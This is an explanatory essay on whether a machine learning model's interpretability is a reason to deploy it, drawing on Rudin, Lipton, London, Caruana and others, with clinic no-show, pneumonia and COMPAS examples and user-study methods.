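# Does interpretability justify deploying a machine learning model? The arguments and the user studies

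## What an interpretable model is, and what deploying a model involves

A machine learning model is a rule for turning facts about a case into a prediction, which a computer has worked out from records of past cases. Doctors use such models to estimate the risk of a stroke, judges to estimate whether a defendant will offend again, and lenders to estimate whether a borrower will repay. Some models are short enough to fit on a card, while others contain millions of numbers and arrive at answers in ways nobody can explain in ordinary words. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, treat interpretability as a system's ability to give people an account they can understand. Many people prefer interpretable models, especially in medicine, criminal justice and welfare. The question is whether being able to understand a model is a reason to use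 it.

### One prediction in three forms

Take a hospital clinic that wants to know which patients will miss their appointments, so that a clerk can telephone them beforehand. An *interpretable model* is a model simple enough that a person can read how it turns inputs into a prediction, such as a short formula, a points score or a small decision tree (a branching series of yes-or-no questions). For the clinic it might be this invented points score:

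| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Missed an appointment in the past 12 months | 2 |
| Under 40 years old | 1 |
| Booked more than 30 days ahead | 1 |

| Total points | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of missing the appointment | 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% |

A 34-year-old patient who missed an appointment last spring and booked this one two weeks ahead has 3 points and a risk of 50%. The clerk can add up the points on paper, and can see that the missed appointment counts double and that booking earlier would have raised the risk to 73%. The percentages come from the logistic function, a standard curve for turning a total into a probability: $p = 1/(1+e^{-(s-3)})$, where $s$ is the number of points.

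The inputs are realistic. *Characterising the nationwide burden and predictors of unkept outpatient appointments* reports that, in its models for the English National Health Service (NHS), the time since a patient's last missed appointment supplied about 25% of the predictive value, the number missed in the past year 13%, and age 10%. The form is also realistic. *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (Ustun and Rudin, 2016) reproduces CHADS₂, a stroke risk score that gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or over, and two for an earlier stroke or mini-stroke. A total of zero corresponds to a risk of 1.9%, and a total of six to 18.2%. A panel of experts chose the items and points, but a computer can also derive such scores from data.

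A *black box* is a model whose workings the user cannot see or cannot follow. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, says a model can be a black box because its function is too complicated for any human to comprehend or because it is proprietary. Suppose the clinic uses a random forest, which averages the answers of several hundred decision trees. For the same patient, it returns only "50%". Epic, an American supplier of electronic health records, offers a no-show model that is a black box for both reasons. *Estimated no-show rate from the electronic record strongly correlates with endoscopy no-show* describes it as a proprietary random forest, and Agovi, Serdarevic and colleagues (2025), in *External Validation of an EHR-Based Model for Risk of Patient No-Show*, report that more than 142 health care organisations use it.

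A *post-hoc explanation* is an account of a model's prediction, produced by a separate method after the model has been trained. For the forest's prediction about the 34-year-old patient, it might start with the average risk of all patients, 17%, then add 20 percentage points for a missed appointment last year, 9 for age and 4 for everything else, for a total of 50%. SHAP, a widely used method, produces breakdowns of this kind. Another method, LIME, fits a small linear model to the black box's outputs for cases close to the one being explained. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) classes LIME as "model-agnostic" because it works with any black box, whereas saliency maps work only with neural networks and similar models. Saliency maps shade the parts of an image that most influenced the output.

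The two points for a missed appointment are a step in the score's calculation. The list looks similar, but its 20 percentage points are a second method's summary of the forest's behaviour, which may be wrong. A *faithful explanation* correctly describes what the model computed. Rudin points out that close agreement between two models' predictions does not guarantee this, because the second model can match the first while using different inputs. For instance, a method could reproduce the forest's outputs from patients' postcodes when the forest used only their distance from the hospital.

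### Three kinds of transparency

People who call a model readable may mean different things. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that researchers called their models interpretable without defining the term, and he separated three kinds of transparency. *Simulatability* applies to the whole model and requires that a person can take the inputs and parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the prediction. In user studies, simulatability is instead a measure of how well a person can work out what the model will predict for a given case. *Decomposability* applies to the model's parts and requires that each input, parameter and calculation have an intuitive meaning. *Algorithmic transparency* applies to the training procedure. A model has it if, for example, one can prove that training will always settle on a single solution.

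The clinic's score is simulatable and decomposable, but changing it can remove either property. If a statistician extended it to 400 items, each with a weight fitted by logistic regression, the standard method behind such scores, it would no longer be simulatable, because a clerk would have too many items to add up by hand. Every item would still have a plain meaning, and training would still lead to one solution. If she instead kept three items and replaced each with an index that condenses a hundred fields of the patient's record, anyone could still add the three numbers, but the score would no longer be decomposable because nobody could say what each number stands for.

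Even simulatability can hold in one sense and fail in another, as decision trees show. A clerk may reach a prediction by answering fifteen questions, although the tree has thousands of branches and she could never survey it as a whole. Algorithmic transparency hardly applies to CHADS₂, since a committee wrote it.

Lipton denied that linear models, rule lists or decision trees are interpretable by nature, because a deep enough tree can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. He also warned against taking a single weight at face value. For example, a model may link vaccination to a higher or lower risk of flu, depending on whether it also has inputs for old age, infancy and weak immunity. A reader could understand the whole model and still draw the wrong conclusion about vaccines.

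### What a deployment decision compares

Deploying a model means letting its predictions affect what happens in real cases. Whoever decides whether to deploy it has to compare it with other models and with using no model. The comparison depends on the errors in new cases, how those errors are distributed across groups of people, and whether using the model improves anyone's decisions.

New cases matter because a model can do well on the records used to build it and worse on later ones. McMahon, Kluckert and colleagues (2026), in *From prediction to practice*, trained three models on 38,141 appointments for MRI scans at the University Hospital of Zurich: a logistic regression, a random forest, and XGBoost, which builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it. They mainly measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk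 to a randomly chosen patient who missed an appointment than to a randomly chosen patient who came. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The logistic regression scored 0.63 and the other two scored 0.65.

The team chose XGBoost and ran it for 13 months on new appointments, where its AUC fell to 0.61, partly because the appointments had changed. For example, prostate scans had grown more common, and fewer bookings listed "None Given" as their reason, an input that strongly influenced the predictions. The drop was twice the gap between XGBoost and the simpler logistic regression. The team ran only XGBoost on the new appointments, so their results don't show whether logistic regression's AUC would have fallen less.

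A model's predictions can be acceptable on average but wrong for particular groups. Agovi and colleagues tested Epic's model on 92,457 patients of community clinics in Texas and found an AUC of 0.58. Across all patients, the ratio of predicted to actual missed appointments was 0.99. The ratio was 0.86 among non-Hispanic Black patients and 1.27 among non-Hispanic patients who were neither Black nor white. A clinic that telephoned everyone above a fixed predicted risk would therefore fail to call some Black patients who were about to miss a visit.

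Without a model, the clinic can either call every patient or call none. Agovi and colleagues compared the model with these two policies by *net benefit*, a measure that rises with each missed appointment correctly predicted and falls with each needless call. The model did modestly better than both policies, but only when the clinic set its risk cut-off for calling at certain levels between 20% and 30%.

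Deploying a model also requires someone to act on its predictions. Laverty, McCawley and colleagues (2025), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of how a predictive model pilot intervention addresses patient non-attendance*, followed nine outpatient services of an NHS trust that had bought a model to predict which patients would miss appointments. In the first phase, staff rang between 3% and 39% of eligible patients, depending on the service, and were often unsure whether to ring everyone or only those at high risk. Missed appointments fell significantly in three services, all of which were running other schemes against non-attendance at the same time. The evaluation did not examine the model's accuracy. Replacing the purchased model with a readable points score would not have changed the clerks' workload. Much of the dispute over readable models is about whether readability is a reason to deploy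 a model in itself, or only if it leads to fewer errors and better decisions.

### How user studies measure an effect

Too many things changed at once in those three NHS services for anyone to say how much the model contributed. *Random assignment* removes this difficulty. Researchers let chance decide who receives which version of something, so that, apart from luck, the groups differ only in what the researchers gave them. In Zurich, staff telephoned 274 high-risk patients before their scans, and McMahon and colleagues compared them with 460 high-risk patients who got no call. The called patients missed 21.9% of their appointments, and the uncalled patients missed 22.0%. Among the called patients, the 158 who answered missed 18.4%, and the 116 who did not answer missed 26.7%. The conversation may not explain that gap, because chance did not decide who answered, and people who answer the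 telephone may be more likely to keep appointments anyway. The comparison of called with uncalled patients was also only partly random, since high-risk patients on days without calls went straight into the control group.

In *pre-registration*, researchers record their hypotheses, the number of participants and their planned analysis in a public registry before they collect data. Readers can then tell a result the researchers predicted from one they found afterwards among dozens of comparisons.

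Most experiments on how people use models rely on *lay participants*, people with no training in machine learning or in the field of the task. Researchers commonly recruit them as *crowd workers*, who do short paid jobs through an online platform. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on AI advice and found that 20 used lay people or crowd workers, with about 309 participants per study on average. Doshi-Velez and Kim note that lay participants are easier to find in large numbers and that researchers need not pay for the time of highly trained experts. But these studies are less like the real decision, since a crowd worker who rates a defendant's risk is not accountable to a court. They are even less like it when they use a *proxy task*, an artificial task such as guessing the model's output. Studies also differ in whether they give *outcome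 feedback*, which means telling participants the correct answer after each case. With feedback, participants can learn during the study how good the model is.

Different studies score people on different scales, so researchers convert the results into an *effect size*. *Hedges' g* is the difference between the averages of two groups, divided by the typical spread of scores within the groups, with a small correction for small samples:

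$$g = \left(1 - \frac{3}{4(n_1+n_2)-9}\right)\frac{M_1 - M_2}{s}$$

$M_1$ and $M_2$ are the averages, $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of participants, and $s$ is the standard deviation pooled over both groups. Suppose 50 people who see a points score judge 14 of 20 cases correctly on average, 50 people who see a black box judge 12 correctly, and the standard deviation is 4. Then $g$ is just under 0.5. By a rough convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

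A *95% confidence interval* is the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well. If researchers repeated the study many times and computed the interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. In the invented experiment, the interval runs from about 0.10 to 0.89, so the effect could be trivial or large. With 500 people in each group, it would narrow to 0.37 to 0.63.

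An interval that includes zero leaves open whether there is an effect. The Zurich counts give a difference of 0.1 percentage points, with an interval from roughly 6 points fewer missed appointments to 6 points more. Flagel (2026), in *Prediction without intervention*, cites a randomised trial in American primary care in which high-risk patients missed 22.8% of visits with reminder calls and 29.2% without. The Zurich trial found no benefit, but it was too small to rule out one nearly as large as that 6.4-point reduction.

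### Reliance on a model's advice

*Reliance* is the degree to which a person's decision follows the model's advice. It is a behaviour, whereas trust is an attitude, and Raees and Papangelis caution against inferring one from the other, since a person may have to rely on a system without trusting it much. *Overreliance* is following the advice when it is wrong, *underreliance* is rejecting it when it is right, and *appropriate reliance* is following correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice.

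The number of correct decisions does not reveal which of these has occurred. Imagine that the clinic's model labels each of 20 patients "will come" or "will not come" and is right about 15 of them, and that two clerks make the final call:

| | Clerk A | Clerk B |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice when it was right (15 cases) | 15 | 12 |
| Followed the advice when it was wrong (5 cases) | 5 | 2 |
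| Correct decisions (20 cases) | 15 | 15 |

Clerk A accepts all of the model's advice and catches none of its five errors. Clerk B catches three of the errors but also rejects three pieces of good advice. Both make the same number of correct decisions, but if the model got worse, only Clerk B would catch any of its errors.

A person can also agree with a model without relying on it, if they would have given the same answer unaided. To tell agreement from reliance, researchers often ask participants to decide first, then show them the advice and let them revise; 20 of the 22 experiments in the review by Raees and Papangelis did this. Researchers also need the first answers, as a measure of how well people do alone, to calculate *human–AI synergy*, the performance of person and model together minus that of whichever does better alone. Suppose Clerk B gets 13 cases right unaided. With the advice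 she gets 15, two more than before, but the model alone also gets 15, so the synergy is zero.

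## Arguments for and against choosing a model because it is interpretable

Rudin argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions, such as those about bail or medical treatment, should use interpretable models. She gave three reasons. First, a post-hoc explanation cannot be wholly faithful to the black box it explains. Second, an interpretable model often predicts as well as a black box on structured data, such as tables with columns for age or number of arrests. Third, people who can read a model can find its faults. Her argument depends heavily on the claim about accuracy, because a hospital might reasonably accept a model nobody could read if it made far fewer mistakes.

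### Whether post-hoc explanations can be faithful

Rudin argues that an explanation that reproduced everything a black box computes would be the same model, so people could use it and discard the original. An explanation simpler than the black box must therefore differ from it on some cases. If the two agree on 90% of cases, the explanation is wrong about the other 10%, and users do not know which cases those are.

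Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica built a linear model to approximate COMPAS. The model gave weight to race even after accounting for age and criminal history, and ProPublica concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear, and that race correlates with both age and criminal history, so a linear approximation could give weight to race even if COMPAS did not. ProPublica's model was therefore not a reliable guide to what COMPAS computes. COMPAS could still be unfair, since a score can treat groups differently without having race as an input.

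An explanation can also be correct but uninformative. Rudin shows two saliency maps for one photograph of a dog, one marking the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other the evidence for "flute". The maps look almost the same because a saliency map shows which parts of an image the network uses, but not how it uses them.

Rudin's argument that explanations must be unfaithful shows only that a simple account of a complicated model leaves something out, and an incomplete account can still be true. If someone reruns the appointment clinic's random forest with the 34-year-old patient's age changed to 45, and the risk falls from 50% to 41%, that is an exact fact about the forest. Rudin fairly objects that such statements do not help a judge or doctor combine the prediction with information outside the database, but this concerns their usefulness rather than their truth. People who cannot trust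 the explanation may still have grounds to trust the black box, despite Rudin's claim that they cannot, because they can compare its predictions with what actually happened.

*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) tests how much an explanation loses by turning the explanations of a black box back into a predictor and comparing its performance with the original's. The gap was small on the datasets in the study, and the paper estimates the loss at 1% to 2% of $R^2$ (the share of the variation in outcomes that a model accounts for) when inputs are as strongly correlated as they usually are in tables. But a small gap in performance does not prove that the explanations are faithful to the black box. The same paper also describes a programming trap in LIME, where the obvious way to read the output reversed every explanation, so that an input which raised the prediction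 appeared to lower it. The researchers caught the mistake during development, but it illustrates Rudin's warning that anyone who adds an explanation to a black box has two models to troubleshoot.

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, a position paper by Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), repeats the argument about faithfulness. It argues that if a second model were known to explain a black box with complete faithfulness, the first would no longer be a black box, so any explanation of a real black box is either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. The paper mainly recommends verification, in which qualified experts check a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes without claiming to explain how it works. It expressly excludes intrinsically interpretable models from its scope. A hospital could accept all of this criticism and still deploy a well-tested black box with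 no explanation. Unfaithful explanations are a reason to choose an interpretable model only if the hospital also needs to know how the model works.

Interpretable models do not always give people a good explanation. *No silver bullet*, from 2023, argues that someone who reads a decision tree or a list of rules can easily include facts in the explanation that made no difference. Suppose a clinic's tree first checks whether a patient is under 40 and then whether they missed an appointment last year, and everyone who missed one gets a telephone call. A clerk who follows the path for a 34-year-old who missed an appointment would naturally take age as part of the reason for the call, although an older patient would have got the same call. With many inputs, most of a path can be redundant. Readers may therefore need a separate explanation even of an interpretable model. For trees and lists, a computer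 can quickly produce a provably correct one by removing the redundant facts.

### Accuracy on structured data

Rudin calls it a myth that interpretability always requires giving up accuracy. Her best-known example compares COMPAS with a list of three rules. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. On data from Broward County, Florida, the list had similar true and false positive rates to COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors.

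The comparison with COMPAS is a reason not to pay for a secret score, but it is not evidence about random forests or neural networks, because experts designed COMPAS without any standard machine learning method. Rudin also notes that its documentation suggests people could understand the model if its owner published it. A credit-scoring competition in 2018 gives better evidence. The organisers told entrants to build a black box and explain it afterwards. Rudin and her colleagues entered an interpretable model instead, and she reports that interpretable models did as well as black boxes on the competition's data.

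CORELS, the program that found the three rules, searches for the list with the smallest value of

$$\frac{\text{wrong predictions}}{\text{number of cases}} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules}$$

The number $\lambda$ is the penalty for each rule in the list. If it is 0.01, the program adds a rule only when the rule reduces the error rate on the training data by at least one percentage point. Rudin's own method can therefore give up a little accuracy for a shorter list, and whoever sets $\lambda$ decides how much. There are also far too many possible lists to try one by one, so CORELS needs mathematical shortcuts to find the best one in under a minute.

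Why should a short model ever match a complicated one? Rudin's answer is the *Rashomon set*, the set of all models whose accuracy is close to that of the best model anyone has found:

$$\{f : \text{error}(f) \le \text{error}(f_{\text{best}}) + \varepsilon\}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the loss of accuracy that the user regards as negligible. A limited amount of data cannot identify one correct model, so this set may be large and contain models that work in very different ways. The larger and more varied the set is, the more likely it is to include a simple model. Random forests, neural networks and other methods often perform about equally well on the same tabular data, which Rudin takes as a hint that the set is large. She offers this argument as a possible explanation for why accurate interpretable models turn up in many fields, not as a proof that one exists for any particular task. Even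 if one exists, it may be hard to find.

By the same reasoning, an interpretable model's content is less authoritative. If many models fit equally well, a small change to the data or the algorithm may produce a different one. Two clinics could derive equally accurate scores from similar records, one giving points for age and the other for distance from the hospital, and the scores would differ for some patients. Rudin sees this as an advantage, because experts can pick the version that makes most sense to them. A patient may object, though, if an equally good score would have put her at low risk.

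Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), tested a larger kind of interpretable model on two medical tasks. An additive model gives each input its own curve, reads a risk score off each curve, and adds the scores together. The version with pairs also has terms for two inputs at once, which users can view as heat maps:

$$\text{log-odds of the outcome} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i \ne j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

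The team compared these models with logistic regression and two black boxes, a random forest and LogitBoost, which builds a prediction from many small models. The table gives each model's AUC.

| Model | Death from pneumonia | Readmission within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive model | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
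| LogitBoost | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The additive model with pairwise interactions outperformed both black-box models on the pneumonia task and nearly tied with LogitBoost on the readmission task. Logistic regression, the simplest model, performed worst on both tasks.

Studies from 2025 and 2026 mostly find that the performance gap is small, but they differ on whether it is zero. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) tested an explainable boosting machine, a modern form of Caruana's additive model, on health survey data. With one set of inputs it scored 0.8430, compared with 0.8439 for CatBoost, which combines many decision trees, and 0.8432 for a neural network. The researchers had decided in advance that a difference of less than 0.005 would not matter, and the interpretable model was within that margin of every other model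 tested. It also scored 88,413 people in a tenth of a second, while one of the large pre-trained models took over 19 minutes.

*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* found a larger difference. Its black box had an AUC of 0.917, and an additive model had 0.900. Out of 1,000 pairs of one person with the outcome and one without, the black box would rank about 17 more correctly than the additive model. The paper calls this a real loss of accuracy and says that its results are some evidence against Rudin's claim but do not settle it.

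Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of interpretable model. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) ran sixteen interpretable methods on 216 real datasets. When the task was to predict a quantity, explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, usually performed best. When the task was to sort cases into classes, as in deciding who will miss an appointment, no method was consistently best, and standard measures of a dataset's complexity did not help predict which would be. A team that finds one interpretable method worse than a black box has therefore learned little about how the other fifteen would perform. *XNNTab* (2025) presents a neural network designed to be interpretable. It beat standard interpretable models on nearly all the datasets tested, matched XGBoost on two and fell slightly below it on another. Its inventors ran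 the test, so independent results would carry more weight. If the results hold up, interpretable models can be more accurate on nearly all those datasets than the standard ones were.

Interpretable models that match the accuracy of black boxes are also seldom small enough to fit on a card. Caruana's pneumonia model had 56 terms, and his readmission model had more than 4,000. Nobody could simulate the readmission model by hand, though a doctor could look at the few terms that mattered most for one patient. Caruana and his colleagues acknowledge that experts cannot carefully examine every term in a model with so many. A hospital that enlarges an interpretable model to recover accuracy may therefore lose some of what made it attractive, the ability to find its faults.

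The comparison is even harder outside structured data. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics*, a 2021 review, says that intrinsically interpretable models cannot adequately describe many real problems. For images, Rudin describes networks that compare parts of a new picture with typical parts of training pictures, such as the head of a particular kind of sparrow. Rudin reports that they are about as accurate as the ordinary networks they are built from. A user can see which comparisons led to the answer, but not why the network scored two patches of feathers as similar.

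### The pneumonia model

The standard example of a fault that people found by reading a model comes from an American project in the mid-1990s, which trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die. The aim was for hospitals to admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

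A less accurate model in the same project consisted of rules that people could read, one of which was that a history of asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. Caruana, who worked on the project, points out in his summary of a later AAAS talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, that nobody needs a background in medicine to question this rule. The explanation had to come from doctors, who usually admitted pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than others.

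Testing the models on more patients from the same records would not have exposed the fault, because those patients had received the same treatment, so asthma was associated with survival among them too. But a hospital that used such a model to decide whom to admit might send people with asthma home without the care that had kept earlier patients alive.

The team assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct it, such as removing asthma from the inputs, but they rejected the networks because they could not tell what else was wrong with them. For example, if doctors also gave pregnant women with pneumonia especially intensive care, a network might treat pregnancy as a sign of low risk. The team chose logistic regression, although it also gave asthma a negative weight, because anyone could see that weight and change it.

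Twenty years later Caruana and his colleagues trained the additive model with pairs on records of 14,199 patients from the same study, and asthma again appeared to lower the risk. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, probably because doctors had treated those patients early and intensively as well. The graphs also showed that the model barely distinguished between heart rates of 40 and 120. The team found that the records contained no heart rates in that range, because staff had entered all normal rates as zero.

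These findings support Rudin's claim that people can find faults by reading, but they also show that reading is unreliable. Nobody in the 1990s study recognised the problems with lung disease and chest pain, although that study had interpretable models too. Asthma stood out because almost everyone knows that it is bad for the lungs. A misleading weight on blood sodium might not look odd to anyone, and in later experiments with apartment prices, people who could see how a model worked were no better at noticing its serious errors. In the asthma case, the team found the fault in one model and inferred that another shared it. A hospital could therefore train an interpretable model to find faults, correct them in a black box, and deploy the black box, but it could still miss faults that only the black box had.

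The additive model is equally good evidence that a readable model can be unfit to deploy. Anyone could see its curve for asthma, and it had the highest AUC of the five models, but a hospital that used it unedited to decide on admissions would have endangered patients with asthma. Caruana's team suggest deleting the asthma term or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. Doctors would have to decide the size of the increase from their own knowledge, because the records contain too little about what happens to such patients without intensive treatment, and withholding treatment to find out would be unethical. The repaired model would probably look slightly less accurate than the original when tested on the old records.

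Even then, what counts as a fault depends on the model's purpose. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, says the original model is right for health insurers, who want to know how many patients will die under normal care. It needs repair only before someone uses it to choose treatment.

### Testing instead of reading

In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London drew a different lesson from the same case. He argued that the model that gives asthma a low risk is correct as a forecast of who will die under standard care. The mistake is using it to decide who needs care, a task nobody had validated it for. London adds that if the data had included the treatment each patient received, even a simple model could have detected that asthma is dangerous without intensive care. He proposes that regulators approve a model for particular tasks, much as they approve a drug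 for particular conditions.

His wider argument is that medicine already relies on treatments nobody can fully explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and they still do not fully understand why lithium stabilises mood. They were right to use both because the treatments worked. Plausible explanations, however, have seriously misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much tissue as possible in breast cancer because they thought this would stop the cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed they were wrong. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A. They developed more cancer than the control group, and the researchers stopped the trial early.

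London concludes that a general preference for simpler models is a "lethal prejudice" when it leads hospitals to use less accurate ones, because patients suffer from the missed diagnoses and needless tests. According to *Interpretable machine learning for genomics*, Watson and colleagues similarly hold that doctors must use whatever technology gives the best health outcomes on average, even if it is opaque.

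London also demands strong evidence for black boxes. He wants developers to test a model on several datasets, compare it with standard care in prospective trials that measure patients' health, and keep checking it after deployment, so a high AUC on old records is not enough. The Zurich hospital that telephoned patients before their scans ran a prospective trial and found no benefit. Other philosophers reply that preferring the most accurate model can also be what London calls a "lethal prejudice". A diagnosis helps a patient only if doctors interpret it correctly and the patient accepts it, so a less accurate model might do more good if people used it better. Both sides would settle the question by measuring what happens to patients.

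London and Rudin also disagree less than they appear to. London objects to giving up accuracy for interpretability, and Rudin argues that this is rarely necessary on structured data. London's argument gives no reason to prefer a black box when an interpretable model is just as accurate.

Lipton argues that people want interpretability for different reasons and often do not say which. Some want to trust the model. If trust means confidence that the model predicts well, good test results should be enough and interpretability adds nothing. If it means feeling at ease, a person could feel at ease with a bad model. Others want to discover causes, check that the model is fair, or make sure it will work under new conditions. One model can serve some of these aims and fail others. Lipton also suspects that a demand for transparency may sometimes be a concession to institutions that dislike new methods.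 Using a transparent model to win doctors' trust could then get in the way of improving health care.

One can reply to Lipton by stating the aim precisely, but doing so sometimes shows that interpretability is not what matters. For instance, Rudin complains that clerks make typing errors when they fill in the COMPAS survey. If they get each of 130 answers wrong 1% of the time, independently, the chance of at least one mistake is $1 - 0.99^{130}$, or about 73%. With three answers it is about 3%. This is a good reason to use fewer inputs, but a black box with three inputs would have the same advantage. Rudin also suspects that many judges do not know that COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime, and this point is more closely tied to interpretability. Judges could learn of the omission from a published list of inputs, but to decide how much a brutal crime should add to the risk,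 they would also need to see how much the other factors count.

In 2020 the philosopher Maya Krishnan took the objection further, arguing that interpretability has no precise meaning and that people want it mainly as a means to other ends, such as safety and fairness, which they can pursue directly. A hospital can test a model at several sites to check its safety and compare its errors across groups to check for discrimination. Agovi and colleagues needed only the predictions of Epic's no-show model and the patients' attendance to find that the model underestimated missed appointments among Black patients.

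Krishnan's advice works when somebody already suspects the problem and the data contain the outcome that matters. Neither was true of the pneumonia models. Nobody had thought to check patients with asthma separately, and a check would have shown that the models predicted their deaths correctly, because the recorded deaths were those that happened after intensive care. Lipton himself observes that people tend to ask for interpretability when a goal, such as ethical or lawful hiring, is hard to turn into a number that a computer can optimise. The advice is soundest for measurable goals, and reading the model is most useful for discovering that a measurement has left something out.

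### Reasons owed to the people affected

The arguments so far are that interpretability leads to better decisions. Vredenburgh (2021), in *The Right to Explanation*, argues that people have a right to an explanation because they need one to look after their own interests. She calls this *informed self-advocacy*, and it includes being able to represent their interests and values to decision-makers and to adapt their behaviour to the rules. For example, if a benefits office cuts a woman's payments, she cannot point out that it used the wrong income figure unless she knows that income played a part.

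She argues that a right limits what decision-makers may do when the limit is necessary to protect an important and widely shared interest from a common threat, and when the burden it imposes is tolerable. Informed self-advocacy is such an interest, and it matters most in hierarchical institutions that people cannot choose to leave, such as courts and welfare offices. Opaque decisions threaten it, so she concludes that people have a right to a causal explanation, which tells them how the rules produced the decision, and a normative explanation, which tells them what justifies the rules.

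This right does not depend on explanations making predictions more accurate, and an agency might have to honour it even if its predictions became less accurate. But Vredenburgh limits the right to cases where honouring it is not too burdensome. If an interpretable model would lead a welfare office to reject thousands more eligible people, she could consistently allow the office to give reasons in another way.

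An interpretable model does not satisfy the right by itself either. A patient can see from a points score that a missed appointment adds two points, which is part of a causal explanation, but not why a past absence should count at all. A black box might satisfy part of the right if someone could give a true and useful account of how it reached a decision. Rudin's doubts about faithfulness matter most here, because someone who relies on a false explanation may appeal against a decision on the wrong grounds.

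*No right to an explanation* rejects this conclusion for most cases and most kinds of explanation. It distinguishes several versions of a right to an explanation, including a right to have a particular bureaucratic decision explained and a right based on what public institutions owe all citizens, and argues that the most plausible versions fail. People might still have good reason to want explanations, but an agency would not necessarily wrong them by refusing to give one.

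When people adapt to a model's rules, they can also make the model worse. In Lipton's example, a borrower raises her credit score by asking for higher credit limits while spending no more, which improves her ratio of debt to available credit. She is no more able to repay, and if many borrowers do this, the score predicts repayment somewhat less well. Rudin answers that a score open to such tricks was probably badly designed, and that raising one's credit score ought to mean becoming more creditworthy. Her answer suits inputs such as a record of late payments, which a borrower improves by paying on time, but it is harder to apply to inputs that are merely correlated with repayment.

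### When the interpretable model makes more errors

None of these writers holds that interpretability alone justifies deploying a model. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* attributes the strongest view to Rudin, that a high-stakes model *must* be interpretable. This makes interpretability necessary but not sufficient, and Rudin's own policy proposal is weaker. She suggests that, for certain high-stakes decisions, governments should forbid a black box when an interpretable model performs equally well. As a milder alternative, they could require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Caruana wants experts to inspect and repair even a readable model before doctors use it.

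Rudin's ban leaves open what to do when the interpretable model is somewhat less accurate. People might make up the difference by catching more of its errors, and an invented example shows how many they would have to catch. Let $e$ be the share of cases the model gets wrong, $c$ the share of those errors that users correct, and $s$ the share of the model's correct answers that users spoil by overruling them. The share of wrong decisions is then

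$$e(1-c) + (1-e)s$$

Suppose a black box errs in 8% of cases. Its users correct 10% of its errors and spoil 1% of its correct answers, which leaves 8.12% of decisions wrong. An interpretable model for the same task errs in 10% of cases, and its users also spoil 1% of its correct answers. To draw level, they must correct about 28% of its errors. For 10,000 cases the figures are:

| | Black box | Interpretable model |
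|---|---|---|
| Model's errors | 800 | 1,000 |
| Errors that users correct | 80 | 278 |
| Errors that remain | 720 | 722 |
| Correct answers that users spoil | 92 | 90 |
| Wrong decisions | 812 | 812 |

To match the accuracy of the black box and its users together, the interpretable model's users would have to correct nearly three times as large a share of errors as the black box's users do. They would have to do even better to match the black box working alone, because its users introduce more errors than they correct, raising the error rate from 8% to 8.12%.

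The result is sensitive to both the model's accuracy and its users' behaviour. If the interpretable model erred in 8.1% of cases, a gap about as small as some of those in the recent comparisons, its users would need to correct 11% of its errors. But if being able to read the model made users so confident in their own judgement that they changed 2% of its correct answers to wrong ones, instead of 1%, users of the model that errs in 10% of cases would need to correct 37% of its errors instead of 28%. Whether people who can read a model catch that many of its errors has to be tested empirically.

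## Why a claim of interpretability needs tests with people

Calling the clinic's points score interpretable means claiming that clerks can do things like work out a patient's risk, notice a mistake or tell a patient why they got a call. The score has only three items, which is a reason to expect they can. But clerks might misread or ignore it, and nobody can find that out by looking at the score.

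*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) turns this argument into a method. It treats interpretability as a latent property, which nobody can set or measure directly. Researchers instead vary factors that designers control, such as the number of inputs, the complexity of the model, whether its workings are visible and how the screen looks. They then measure outcomes such as how well people predict the model's output, how closely they follow it and whether they notice its mistakes. When the same factor improves one outcome and worsens another, as happened in the paper's experiments with apartment prices, the question "is this model interpretable?" has no single answer.

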